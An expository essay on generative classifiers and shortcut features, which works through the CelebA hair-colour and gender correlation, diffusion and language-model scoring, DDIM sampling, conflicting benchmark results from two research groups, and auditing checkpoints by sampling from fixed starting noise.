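# Using generated samples to find shortcut features in generative classifiers

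## Generative classifiers, shortcut features and how samples are drawn

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or written comments, into a fixed set of labels. Most neural-network classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the input $x$, directly from labelled examples. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of inputs within each class (for example, what photographs of blond people look like and what photographs of everybody else look like). It then picks the class that makes a new input most probable, after allowing for how common each class is.

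Early generative classifiers include Fisher's discriminant analysis (1936) and naive Bayes, which treats the features of an input as independent of one another within each class. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) attribute the limits of these methods to the weak generative models of their time. They used modern models instead. For images they used diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, and for text they used autoregressive language models, which generate one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

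A model that has learned $p(x\mid y)$ can also generate new examples of each class, which an auditor can inspect. If nearly every face that a model generates for the label "blond" is a woman's, the model has associated gender with hair colour. A short appendix to the same paper examines such faces at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

### Core and shortcut features in CelebA

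The standard example is CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with yes-or-no tags for attributes such as blond hair and being male. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it to study shortcut learning in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with hair colour as the label and gender as the attribute that might mislead a classifier. Hair colour is the core feature, meaning the attribute that defines the label. Gender is a shortcut feature because it correlates with the label in the training data, which has few blond men, but does not define it. Many papers call shortcut features "spurious features".

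Two labels and two genders make four groups, and *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each. The totals and the last column are calculated from these counts.

| Label | Women | Men | Total | Men as share of class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 | 5.7% |
| Non-blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 | 48.3% |

The sum is 162,770 images, which matches the figure that Sagawa and colleagues give, as does the 1,387 for blond men.

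The last column matters most for anyone inspecting generated faces. A model that faithfully reproduced its training data would generate a man in about 6% of blond pictures and about 48% of non-blond ones. This difference of 42.6 percentage points is already present in the training photographs.

In the table, about 24% of the women and about 2% of the men are blond. Being a man therefore nearly rules out the label "blond", but being a woman does not make it likely. A rule that called every woman blond would mislabel 71,629 women, whereas a rule that called nobody blond would be right 85% of the time.

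The usual group names can be confusing because "minority" refers to the direction of the correlation, not group size. In the majority groups, blond women and non-blond men, the shortcut feature agrees with the label as usual. The minority groups are those where it does not, which *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists as blond men and non-blond women. Yet non-blond women are the largest of the four groups, at 44% of the training set. When authors refer to *the* minority group in CelebA, they generally mean blond men, who make up less than 1% of the images.

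Average accuracy can hide a failure on such a small group, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut feature. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary discriminative network on CelebA, and its test accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

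### Classification by Bayes' rule

To get from $p(x\mid y)$ to a decision, a generative classifier uses Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the prior, the probability of the class before seeing the input. The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier can leave it out and choose the class with the highest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$.

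Suppose a classifier used only the gender of the person in each CelebA photograph. A man is about 8.4 times as probable among non-blond images as among blond ones (48.3% against 5.7%), and a woman is about 1.8 times as probable among blond images as among non-blond ones (94.3% against 51.7%). With equal priors for the two classes, Bayes' rule gives a woman a 65% chance of being blond and a man 11%, so the classifier labels every woman blond and every man non-blond. With the prior from the training set, where 15% of the images are blond, the chances fall to 24% and 2%, so the classifier labels everyone non-blond.

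A real photograph shows far more than gender, and $p(x\mid y)$ covers all of it, including hair, skin, background, lighting and the angle of the head. Clearly visible hair would probably outweigh everything else, but when the hair is in shadow or under a hat, a factor of eight against a man could well decide the classification.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) describes a uniform prior, with the same $p(y)$ for every class, as a common assumption. The prior then cancels, and the classifier compares classes by $p(x\mid y)$ alone. It has to compute $p(x\mid y)$ once for each class, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, whereas a discriminative network gives the probabilities of all its labels in a single forward pass.

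### Scoring an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns from images that somebody has deliberately spoiled. The training program takes a clean image $x$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $t$, typically between 1 and 1,000, sets the noise level. As $t$ increases, the factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from close to 1, where the image is almost clean, to close to 0, where it is almost all noise. The network takes the noisy image, the noise level and the label, and returns an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$. Training minimizes the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. The label helps because a network given "blond" as input can better separate noise from pale hair.

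Nobody can read $p(x\mid y)$ off such a network directly. What the network does provide is a lower bound on $\log p(x\mid y)$, known as the ELBO (evidence lower bound), and for diffusion models this bound comes down to a sum of the same squared errors. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into a procedure that they named Diffusion Classifier. The 2025 paper, by the same first author, uses it too. For a face from CelebA it runs as follows:

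1. Draw a noise level $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$ at random, and mix the noise into the photograph.
2. Run the network on the noisy photograph with the label "blond", then again with the label "non-blond".
3. For each label, compute the squared error between the predicted noise and the noise that went in.
4. Repeat with many new draws and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

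As a formula, the score for a label is minus the expected error:

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\;\approx\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\!\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\rVert^2\right]+C$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every label, so it does not affect which one is chosen. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper omits the minus sign from the equation, which would make the label with the highest denoising error the most probable. The mistake is only in the formula, since the text beside it picks the class with the lowest denoising error. The 2023 paper includes the sign, and *DiffImaginE* (2026), which applies the same scoring to a different task, also treats a class with lower error as more probable.

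The approximation simplifies the exact bound, which weights the noise levels unequally and contains a further term for the last step of denoising. The 2023 paper drops that term because it is typically small, and weights all levels equally because other weightings hurt accuracy. The resulting numbers rank labels well enough, but they are no longer on the scale of true log-probabilities. This matters only when the prior is unequal, because an auditor who wanted to add $\log p(y)$ would then have to work out the right scale first.

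Step 2 uses the same noise for both labels, which makes the whole procedure workable. The prediction error depends so heavily on the noise drawn that thousands of independent draws would not reliably tell the classes apart. The difference between two labels' errors on the same noise varies much less. Li and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, comparing the correct label with "Samoyed", another breed of white dog. Paired tests in statistics use the same method when each patient serves as their own control.

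Some noise levels are also more useful for classification than others. On a dataset of pet breeds, classifying from a single noise level worked best around $t=500$, the middle of the range. This makes sense because under light noise the network hardly needs the label, and under heavy noise too little of the animal remains to judge whether the label fits. But spreading the draws evenly over all levels worked better than concentrating them in the middle.

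The 2025 experiments add noise to a compressed version of each photograph rather than to its pixels. An encoder first turns the photograph, which has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, and the diffusion model works on that grid. This reduces the image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, so modelling it takes much less computation.

Classification still takes a lot of computation. For CelebA, Li and colleagues used 100 noise draws with each of the two classes, so one photograph takes 200 passes through a network of 395 million parameters. The 19,962 images of the test set take almost 4 million passes. With many classes, the computation becomes impractical unless the procedure drops unlikely classes early. Even with such pruning, the 2023 method took about 1,000 seconds to classify one image among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large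 collection of labelled photographs, with the image generator Stable Diffusion as the classifier.

### Scoring a text with a language model

Text is simpler, because an autoregressive model gives the probability of a sequence exactly. Such a model normally starts from a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Li and colleagues replace it with a class token, one for each label, and otherwise train the model as usual. Their text benchmark is CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the label is "toxic" or "non-toxic". For a comment with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the class token and everything before it:

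$$\log p_\theta(x\mid y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},\,y)$$

The classifier computes this sum once with each class token in front of the comment and picks the label with the higher total. The sum involves no random draws that would need averaging, so classifying a comment takes two passes.

A shortcut feature can affect the classification through this sum. A word that is twice as probable after the "toxic" token as after the "non-toxic" one adds $\log 2\approx 0.69$ to the lead of "toxic", whether the word is an insult or the name of a religion. Over a comment of a hundred tokens, many such words can together add more to the lead than one plain insult does.

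To generate a comment, the model starts with a class token, then repeatedly samples the next token from its predicted probabilities and appends it until the comment ends.

### Drawing a sample from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates with the same network that does the scoring, and no photograph goes in. The program draws an array of pure Gaussian noise, $x_T$, which is the starting noise, and chooses a label. The network estimates the noise in the array. From that estimate the program works out what the clean image would be, then moves to a version with slightly less noise, and calls the network again. After enough rounds a picture is left. (In the 2025 set-up what is left is a compressed picture, and a decoder turns it back into pixels.)

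Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote one update rule that covers a whole family of samplers. In the notation used above, a single step is

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)+\sigma_t z$$

$$\text{with}\quad \hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

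The term $\hat x_0$ is the current guess at the clean image. The middle term puts back some of the predicted noise, so that the array has the right noise level for the next step. The last term adds fresh random noise $z$, in an amount set by $\sigma_t$. (Readers who go to the original will find $\alpha_t$ where most later papers, and the formulas here, have $\bar\alpha_t$.)

Whether sampling is random depends on $\sigma_t$, which Song and colleagues control with a single number, $\eta$. At $\eta=1$ the rule is the older stochastic sampler, DDPM, which adds new noise during sampling, so the same starting noise can lead to very different images. At $\eta=0$ the last term is zero and the rule is DDIM, a deterministic sampler. For a given network, label and schedule of steps, DDIM turns each starting noise into exactly one image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit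 Models* (2026) also describes the image as uniquely determined by the initial noise.

A deterministic sampler makes fixed-noise sampling possible. The auditor keeps the starting noise the same and changes only the label or the checkpoint, so any difference between the two images must come from that change. With a stochastic sampler, the difference could also come from the noise added during sampling, unless the auditor stored and reused that noise too.

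DDIM can also skip noise levels. Song and colleagues generated pictures in 20 to 100 steps that were comparable to those from the full 1,000. At 50 steps, generating a new face takes 50 passes through the network, a quarter of the 200 used to classify an existing one.

Many image generators add guidance, a setting that pushes samples harder towards the requested class at the cost of variety. The usual form comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program now and then replaces the label with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that the network also learns to predict noise without knowing the class. During sampling, a mixture of two predictions takes the place of $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$:

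$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

Setting $w=0$ gives no guidance, and larger values exaggerate the label's effect on the prediction. Guidance requires two passes through the network at each step, and the samples no longer follow $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution that the classifier uses. The weight is easy to misread because there are two conventions for it. In *Classifier-free Guidance with Adaptive Scaling* (2025) and many other places, a weight of 1 means no guidance, whereas in the formula here $w=1$ already gives noticeable guidance.

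Scoring and sampling are easy to confuse because they use the same network, labels and noise. To score a real face, the classifier gives the network noisy copies of it, and the network makes one prediction per label for each copy. The output is two average errors, one for each label. Sampling doesn't use a real face. Each of the network's predictions feeds into the next for dozens of steps, and the output is a new face.

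The two operations also lead to different measurements. The attribute gap is the difference between the classes in how often their samples show an attribute, such as the face being a man's. To measure it, an attribute labeller, either a person or another model, decides whether each sample shows the attribute. The natural comparison is the 42.6-point gap in the CelebA photographs. Reliance is how much the classifier's decision changes when one attribute of the input changes and the rest stays the same. Measuring it requires scoring two versions of a face with the classifier.

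## Why a generative classifier still has to be checked for shortcuts

Learning $p(x\mid y)$ does not by itself keep shortcuts out of a classifier, so auditors still have a use for generated samples. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues came close to claiming that it does, and their benchmark results are good. But other groups have trained generative classifiers that depend on shortcuts as heavily as discriminative ones, or more so.

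### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five datasets with deliberately hard tests: CelebA, CivilComments, Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds, and the shortcut is whether the background is land or water. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue. Its training images come from three hospitals and its test images from a fourth, which may stain its slides differently. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test measures performance on the region where the classifier does worst, using images from a different period than the training images.

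They trained all the classifiers from scratch. They tuned each one and decided when to stop training using class-balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on ordinary validation data, which required no knowledge of the shortcut. The baselines were ordinary training and three methods meant to reduce shortcut learning. One, Just Train Twice, trains a network, finds the examples it misclassifies and trains a second network with extra copies of them. Another draws training examples equally from every class. The table shows the best baseline on each hard test, along with that baseline's accuracy on ordinary test data.

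| Benchmark | Hard test, best baseline (%) | Hard test, generative (%) | Ordinary test, same baseline (%) | Ordinary test, generative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.9 | 79.4 | 88.1 | 96.8 |
| CelebA | 68.9 | 69.4 | 94.1 | 91.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 90.8 | 95.2 | 98.3 |
| FMoW | 31.8 | 35.8 | 52.1 | 62.8 |
| CivilComments | 58.1 | 61.4 | 90.1 | 79.8 |

The generative classifier scores highest on all five hard tests, but by very different margins. On CelebA, the baseline that balances the classes comes within half a point, a gap equivalent to classifying about one more photograph of a blond man correctly.

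The largest lead is 46.5 points, on Waterbirds, but some of it comes from outside the training data, because the encoder that compresses the photographs for the diffusion model was pretrained. When Li and colleagues replaced that encoder with a simple linear compression fitted to each dataset, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the 32.9% baseline. On Camelyon17, the same change raised accuracy at the fourth hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%, so the result there doesn't depend on the pretrained encoder.

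Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the hard test against accuracy on the ordinary one for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lie on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, so their lead on the hard test is about what their higher ordinary accuracy would predict. They lie above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results are noisy. The evidence that generative classifiers are especially resistant to shortcuts therefore comes mainly from datasets where their lead in the table is small.

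Training from scratch makes the comparison fair but unusual, because people often build image classifiers from a pretrained network. In a preliminary test on CelebA, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a discriminative network pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped, but the network still fell short of the generative classifier's trend.

### Learning from the majority examples

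Their explanation starts with what happens to easy examples during training. A discriminative network minimizes $-\log p(y\mid x)$, and the derivative of this loss with respect to the true label's score is $p(y\mid x)-1$. If the network gives a non-blond man a 50% chance of being non-blond, the derivative is −0.5. Once it has learned that men are rarely blond and raises that chance to 98%, the derivative is −0.02. His photograph now affects training 25 times less, even though the network may hardly have used his hair to classify him.

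A generative model can't stop learning from an example this way. It has to predict the noise in every part of the photograph, including the hair, and it can't do that from gender alone.

To test the explanation, Li and colleagues measured the size of the gradient from each training example in CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and then also decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had very similar gradients, which grew slightly over training.

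The explanation predicts this, but the test is weak. As Li and colleagues note, the gradient for a single example never reaches zero in a generative model, because some change to the parameters would always make that example more probable. That change could concern spelling or punctuation, so a large gradient doesn't show that the model is learning what makes a comment toxic.

Another experiment is more informative because it keeps the network the same. Li and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on CivilComments with three different objectives. Its accuracy in the worst group was 35.7% when trained to predict only the label, 35.4% when trained to predict the comment and then the label, and 61.4% when trained as a generative classifier, with the label before the comment. Learning to model text therefore improved worst-group accuracy only when the model also used the label to predict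 the text. Li and colleagues also ruled out size as the explanation. The diffusion model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest discriminative network, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds.

### When the core feature is noisy

Li and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which each type of classifier wins, using artificial data with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and three kinds of feature:

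$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}=\begin{cases}\;\;\,yB & \text{with probability } 0.9\\ -yB & \text{with probability } 0.1\end{cases},\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2)$$

The core feature is centred on the label, the shortcut feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the noise features (1,024 in the main experiment) carry no information about the label. With $\sigma=0.15$, the core feature is precise enough that a classifier using it alone would get nearly every example right.

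The discriminative method was logistic regression, and the generative one was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian distribution to each class with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Both were about equally accurate on average, but LDA gave the shortcut feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression kept using the feature until it was trained on thousands. On data that a straight boundary can separate, logistic regression moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, and both the shortcut and the noise features help to widen the margin.

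Li and colleagues then raised $\sigma$ from 0.15 to 0.6, and the result reversed. LDA now did worse than logistic regression, both on average and in the minority group.

The LDA formula shows why. Its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1}-\mu_{-1})$, the distance between the class means divided by the variance within a class. With unlimited data the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,x_{\text{core}}+\frac{1.6}{0.36\,B}\,x_{\text{spu}}$$

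and the classifier predicts $+1$ when $s(x)$ is positive. The shortcut feature always contributes 4.4 points in one direction or the other, whatever $B$ is. A typical core feature contributes 89 points when $\sigma=0.15$ but only 5.6 when $\sigma=0.6$. In the first case the shortcut can't change the outcome, and in the second it nearly cancels the core feature whenever the two disagree.

LDA also gives the shortcut too much weight. A feature that agrees with the label nine times out of ten should contribute $\log 9\approx2.2$ to the log-odds, but LDA treats this two-valued feature as a Gaussian and doubles its contribution. The next table shows the accuracies these formulas give at $\sigma=0.6$ with unlimited training data.

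| Classifier | Majority (%) | Minority (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Exact $p(x\mid y)$ with Bayes' rule | 99.0 | 84.3 | 97.5 |
| LDA | 99.9 | 63.1 | 96.2 |

The middle row matters most for auditing. Even a perfect generative model uses the shortcut here, because it improves average accuracy. A perfect discriminative model would make the same decisions, since both would compute the true $p(y\mid x)$. The two types can differ only in how their estimates deviate from it, which depends on the amount of data, the network and the training procedure.

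Li and colleagues mapped some of this dependence in a toy model with 32 training examples, varying the size of the shortcut feature and the variance of the noise. When the noise was strong, generative classifiers tended to have higher average and minority accuracy, because the discriminative ones overfitted to the noise. When the noise was weak, discriminative classifiers did better on both measures. In between, the discriminative classifier had higher average accuracy and the generative one had higher minority accuracy. Li and colleagues concluded that neither kind is always better. They also assigned their five benchmarks to these regions, but only after seeing the results, and they concede that the toy model's quantities are hard to map onto real images or text. An auditor therefore can't use the regions to tell in advance which kind of classifier will do better on a new dataset.

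### Generative classifiers that learned the shortcut

Shortcut learning in generative classifiers was already known by 2025. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found in *Chroma-VAE* that "generative models alone are not sufficient" to prevent it. They worked with variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it.

Most of the experiments used a hybrid in which a discriminative classifier reads the code. On coloured handwritten digits, with the link between colour and label reversed at test time, the hybrid scored 13.2% and an ordinary classifier scored 17.8%. This result is consistent with the CivilComments experiment, in which learning to predict the comment as well as the label made no difference. But the hybrid's score is little evidence about true generative classifiers, because the hybrid never learns $p(x\mid y)$.

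In an appendix, Yang and colleagues tested a VAE-based generative classifier that relies on a shortcut. They pasted a small blue square onto 90% of the blond faces in CelebA's training set and onto none of the others. At test time, they put the square on every non-blond face and left it off every blond one. The generative classifier scored 3.95% and the ordinary one 4.45%. With no squares anywhere, the two classifiers scored 61.2% and 90.9%, respectively.

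Even an accurate generative model could fail almost completely on reversed squares. No non-blond face in the training data had a square, so an accurate $p(x\mid\text{non-blond})$ would give a face with a square almost no probability, and by Bayes' rule the classifier would label it blond whatever its hair looked like. A weak model is a more likely cause of the 61.2% result, since there were no squares to affect the classification.

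Yang and colleagues' remedy, Chroma-VAE, divides the code into two parts and trains a classifier on only the first. The shortcut tends to end up in that part because it predicts the label efficiently. They then discard that classifier and train another on the second part. This new classifier scored 87.2% with the squares reversed. They expected the method to work less well on shortcuts that carry a lot of information, such as the whole background in Waterbirds.

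Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) tested the more recent claims directly in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They objected that Li and colleagues' toy experiment changed the estimation method as well as the type of learning. LDA computes its solution in one step from a formula that suits Gaussian data, whereas logistic regression finds its solution step by step. The difference between their results might therefore come from the estimation method instead of from generative learning.

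Kasa and colleagues therefore trained two small neural networks with the same procedure on similar data, again with a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network had 17,410 parameters. The generative one, a model called MADE that predicts each feature from the label and the features before it, had 18,440. MADE did worse overall and in the worst group at every amount of training data. As the researchers increased the number of noise features from 2 to 64, MADE's performance fell to nearly random, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. A pair of small transformers showed the same pattern in the worst group.

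This is a fairer comparison of training procedures, but MADE describes each feature with a single Gaussian. Within one class, 90% of the shortcut values cluster around one number and 10% around its opposite, and a single Gaussian can't represent two clusters. If the clusters are well separated, MADE will overestimate how informative the shortcut is, for the same reason that LDA does. A more flexible density model might have done better, but Kasa and colleagues didn't report one.

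The next experiment used film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, labelled positive or negative. A language model rewrote the reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English while keeping their sentiment, so that "an edgy thriller" might become "a thrilling yarn". In the training data, slang went mostly with positive reviews and Shakespearean English with negative ones. At the strongest setting, 90/10, the accuracy of a generative classifier built on GPT-2 fell to nearly 0% in its worst group. BERT, a discriminative text model, also did poorly, at about 27%.

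Kasa and colleagues report overall accuracy of about 90% for both models. That figure can't come from the test set they describe, in which each review gets a random style. With four groups of roughly equal size, a score near zero in one group limits overall accuracy to about 75%. The 90% probably comes from data in which style still correlates with sentiment. On such data, a classifier that used only the style would get exactly 90% overall and 0% in the worst group, so GPT-2's results are about as bad as shortcut learning can make them.

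Medical images are a third area of dispute. A 2025 conference paper by Stanley, Forkert and Wilms, *Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?*, is among the work Kasa and colleagues cite for the belief that generative classifiers are less prone to shortcuts. The paper, subtitled an initial investigation, uses synthetic brain images, which suit this question because the researcher decides what the disease looks like. Stanley, Wilms and Forkert (2023) had earlier built a framework around brain images with known disease effects and known sources of bias, so it is clear which feature is core and which is the shortcut. Real scans add variation that nobody designed, and the toy experiments show that irrelevant variation can change which classifier performs better.

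### Opposite results on the same comments

The disagreement is easiest to examine on CivilComments, because both groups used it to train the same three kinds of model: a discriminative model, an autoregressive model that predicts the label after the comment, and a generative classifier that puts the label before the comment. Each cell below gives overall accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

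| Study and model size | Discriminative | Label after the comment | Label before the comment (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasa and colleagues, 3.3 million parameters | 91.6 / 38.1 | 89.3 / 3.8 | 88.6 / 0.0 |
| Kasa and colleagues, 30.3 million | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 89.7 / 27.1 |
| Kasa and colleagues, 120.4 million | 91.9 / 42.2 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 90.0 / 36.7 |
| Kasa and colleagues, pretrained | 93.0 / 44.8 | 92.5 / 40.6 | 88.3 / 32.8 |
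| Li and colleagues, 42 million | 91.4 / 35.7 | 91.7 / 35.4 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

Moving the label to the front raises worst-group accuracy by 26 points in Li and colleagues' row but lowers it in every row from Kasa and colleagues.

The score of 0.0 appears to come from a model that never predicts "toxic", so it isn't good evidence of a demographic shortcut. Kasa and colleagues describe it as complete failure on the hardest demographic group, but the model's accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 score (an average over the classes that counts common ones more) of 0.833 are exactly what it would get by calling every comment non-toxic. Another of their small models, a masked language model, has the same three scores to the last digit.

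That leaves 27% to 37% for the larger models, which is still below BERT's 42% to 45%. Pretraining can't explain the conflict, because the generative classifier also does worse in the rows where Kasa and colleagues trained from scratch. Model size can't explain it either, since 30 million and 42 million parameters are not far apart. The class priors don't explain it, because both groups ignored them and chose the label that made the comment more probable. Using the true prior would have shifted the comparison towards "non-toxic" by only about 2 points of log-probability, as much as three words that are each twice as probable in non-toxic comments.

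The choice of checkpoint is a more plausible explanation. Li and colleagues selected models by class-balanced accuracy, which gives the rare toxic comments as much total weight as the common non-toxic ones. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which gives most of the weight to non-toxic comments. The overall accuracies fit this explanation. Only about 11% of the comments are toxic, yet Li and colleagues' generative classifier gets 20% of all comments wrong, so it must be labeling many non-toxic comments as toxic. A classifier that labels more comments as toxic will catch more of the toxic comments in every demographic group. If the groups with the lowest accuracy were made up of toxic comments, its worst-group score would rise even if it depended on the shortcut just as much.

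Li and colleagues' table offers a partial check on this. Their class-balancing baseline, which also makes a classifier more likely to predict "toxic", raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 58.1% and lowered overall accuracy by only half a point. Compared with that baseline, the generative classifier has 3.3 points higher worst-group accuracy but 10.3 points lower overall accuracy. The proper comparison would be a discriminative model with its threshold lowered until its error rate was also 20%, but neither group reports one.

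Chance or tuning may also explain part of the conflict. Both studies trained models from scratch to predict the label after the comment. These models should behave alike, and their overall accuracies match at about 92%, but their worst-group accuracies are 35.4% in one study and 52.9% to 54.0% in the other. Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for their text models. Since two nominally similar models can differ by about 18 points, a 3-point lead over a baseline or a 5-point deficit against BERT is weak evidence of a real difference.

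The toy experiments conflict for other reasons. Li and colleagues used 1,024 noise features, and logistic regression overfitted to them. Kasa and colleagues used at most 64, and these hurt the generative model, perhaps because each one adds a small error to the comparison of $p(x\mid y)$ between classes. The experiments also differ in their density models and in the precision of the core feature. Changing that precision alone reversed the result in Li and colleagues' experiment.

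Li and colleagues and Kasa and colleagues both start from the premise that a generative classifier has to model the whole input. Li and colleagues therefore expect it to learn the core feature even when a shortcut is present, while Kasa and colleagues expect it to learn the shortcut too. Both are right about what the model learns, but its decision depends on how much each feature adds to the difference in log-probability between the classes, which varies from one dataset to the next. A writing style affects almost every word of a review, while the sentiment may depend on two or three, which could explain the collapse on SST-2. By the same reasoning, the background should dominate in Waterbirds, where it usually fills most of the picture, yet the generative classifier did very well there.

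An auditor can't tell whether a classifier uses a shortcut from the fact that it is generative, or from the same method's good result on another dataset. Results can vary even between models trained on the same dataset. Li and colleagues found that a model 5.5 times larger did significantly worse at the fourth hospital in Camelyon17, and that accuracy on Waterbirds fell when they trained for too long. The auditor therefore has to examine the specific model and checkpoint that somebody intends to use.

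## Sampling from the same noise at successive checkpoints

A batch of samples shows which attributes a model associates with a label at one point in training. Regenerating the batch from the same starting noise at other checkpoints shows when the association formed and whether it was still changing when training stopped. Li and colleagues tried this on CelebA.

### The procedure

For a classifier built on a diffusion model, the check takes six steps:

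1. Save checkpoints throughout training, more often near the beginning, when the samples change fastest. Include the checkpoint that will go into use.
2. Draw a set of starting noises once and store the arrays themselves.
3. Fix the labels, the deterministic sampler and all its settings, such as the number of steps.
4. At every checkpoint, generate one image for each combination of noise and label.
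5. Arrange the images in one grid per label, with a row for each noise and a column for each checkpoint.
6. Under the columns, plot the validation loss and the class-balanced accuracy at each checkpoint.

Each row then follows one noise through training, and each column shows the variety of faces at one checkpoint. Two cells in the same position in the "blond" and "non-blond" grids are generated with only the label changed.

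Generating the pictures takes much less computation than measuring accuracy. Twenty checkpoints, 64 noises and two labels make 2,560 faces, which need 128,000 passes through the network at 50 steps each. Measuring accuracy on the CelebA test set once takes almost 4 million passes. An auditor who wants to plot accuracy and validation loss at every checkpoint would therefore probably use a few hundred validation images from each class. The same passes can provide both curves, because the validation loss is the denoising error with the correct label.

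### The blond man in the last sample

In Li and colleagues' figure, samples from successive checkpoints appear above the two curves. The first sample has obvious visual artefacts, although the classifier already has a class-balanced accuracy of 90% at that checkpoint. As training continues, the loss falls and the accuracy rises. The last sample is a blond man. Li and colleagues conclude that the model has made blond men more probable and now links hair colour to gender less strongly.

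A generative classifier can produce poor samples and still be accurate because classification depends only on which label makes a photograph more probable. Li and colleagues illustrate this by mixing the model with another source of images that ignores the label. Suppose one sample in a hundred comes from the original model and the other 99 are photographs of cats, whichever label the auditor requests. The samples would be almost useless as pictures of faces. But the cat photographs add the same amount to an image's probability under both labels, so with equal priors the classifier makes the same decisions about faces as before.

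A real early checkpoint probably has the more ordinary problem that small errors can build up during sampling, because each prediction feeds into the next, unlike in scoring.

The relation between loss and accuracy also held when the model eventually overfitted on Waterbirds, where its accuracy fell as the validation loss rose.

The conclusion about blond men has much weaker support. Li and colleagues write of "a fixed starting noise" and "the sample from the last checkpoint", which suggests that they followed a single noise, and they don't explain how they chose it. One face can show that the model is able to generate a blond man, but not that blond men have become more common. Even if men stayed at 5.7% of blond samples, as in the training data, the samples from some noises could change from a woman to a man between two checkpoints while others changed from a man to a woman.

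The non-blond samples matter too, because the link between hair colour and gender depends on both classes. If men rose from 4% to 6% of the blond samples and from 20% to 48% of the non-blond ones, gender would predict the label better than before, even though blond men had become more common.

A real increase in blond men could also mean that the model was reproducing the correlation in its training data more closely, rather than overcoming it. If an early checkpoint generated no blond men, a rise to 5.7% would mean that the model had learned the training data accurately. Li and colleagues' caption fits this reading, because it describes the model as "correctly" modelling less correlation.

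The accuracy curve can't be used to answer the question, because blond men barely affect it. If they make up 5.7% of the blond validation images, going from classifying none of them correctly to all of them would raise accuracy on the blond class by 5.7 points and class-balanced accuracy by about 2.9 points. An auditor who has gender tags for the validation images should plot a separate curve for blond men.

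Sampling from a few dozen starting noises per label would also show whether the change from woman to man was typical or peculiar to one noise, although a reliable percentage may need many more. Even then, the percentage would describe what the model generates, not what determines its classifications.

### Why the same noise gives comparable images

In practice, the mapping from noise to faces is very stable across checkpoints, and even between separately trained models. The training objective doesn't guarantee this. Without that stability, two checkpoints could turn the same noise into unrelated people, and a change of gender along a row would mean very little.

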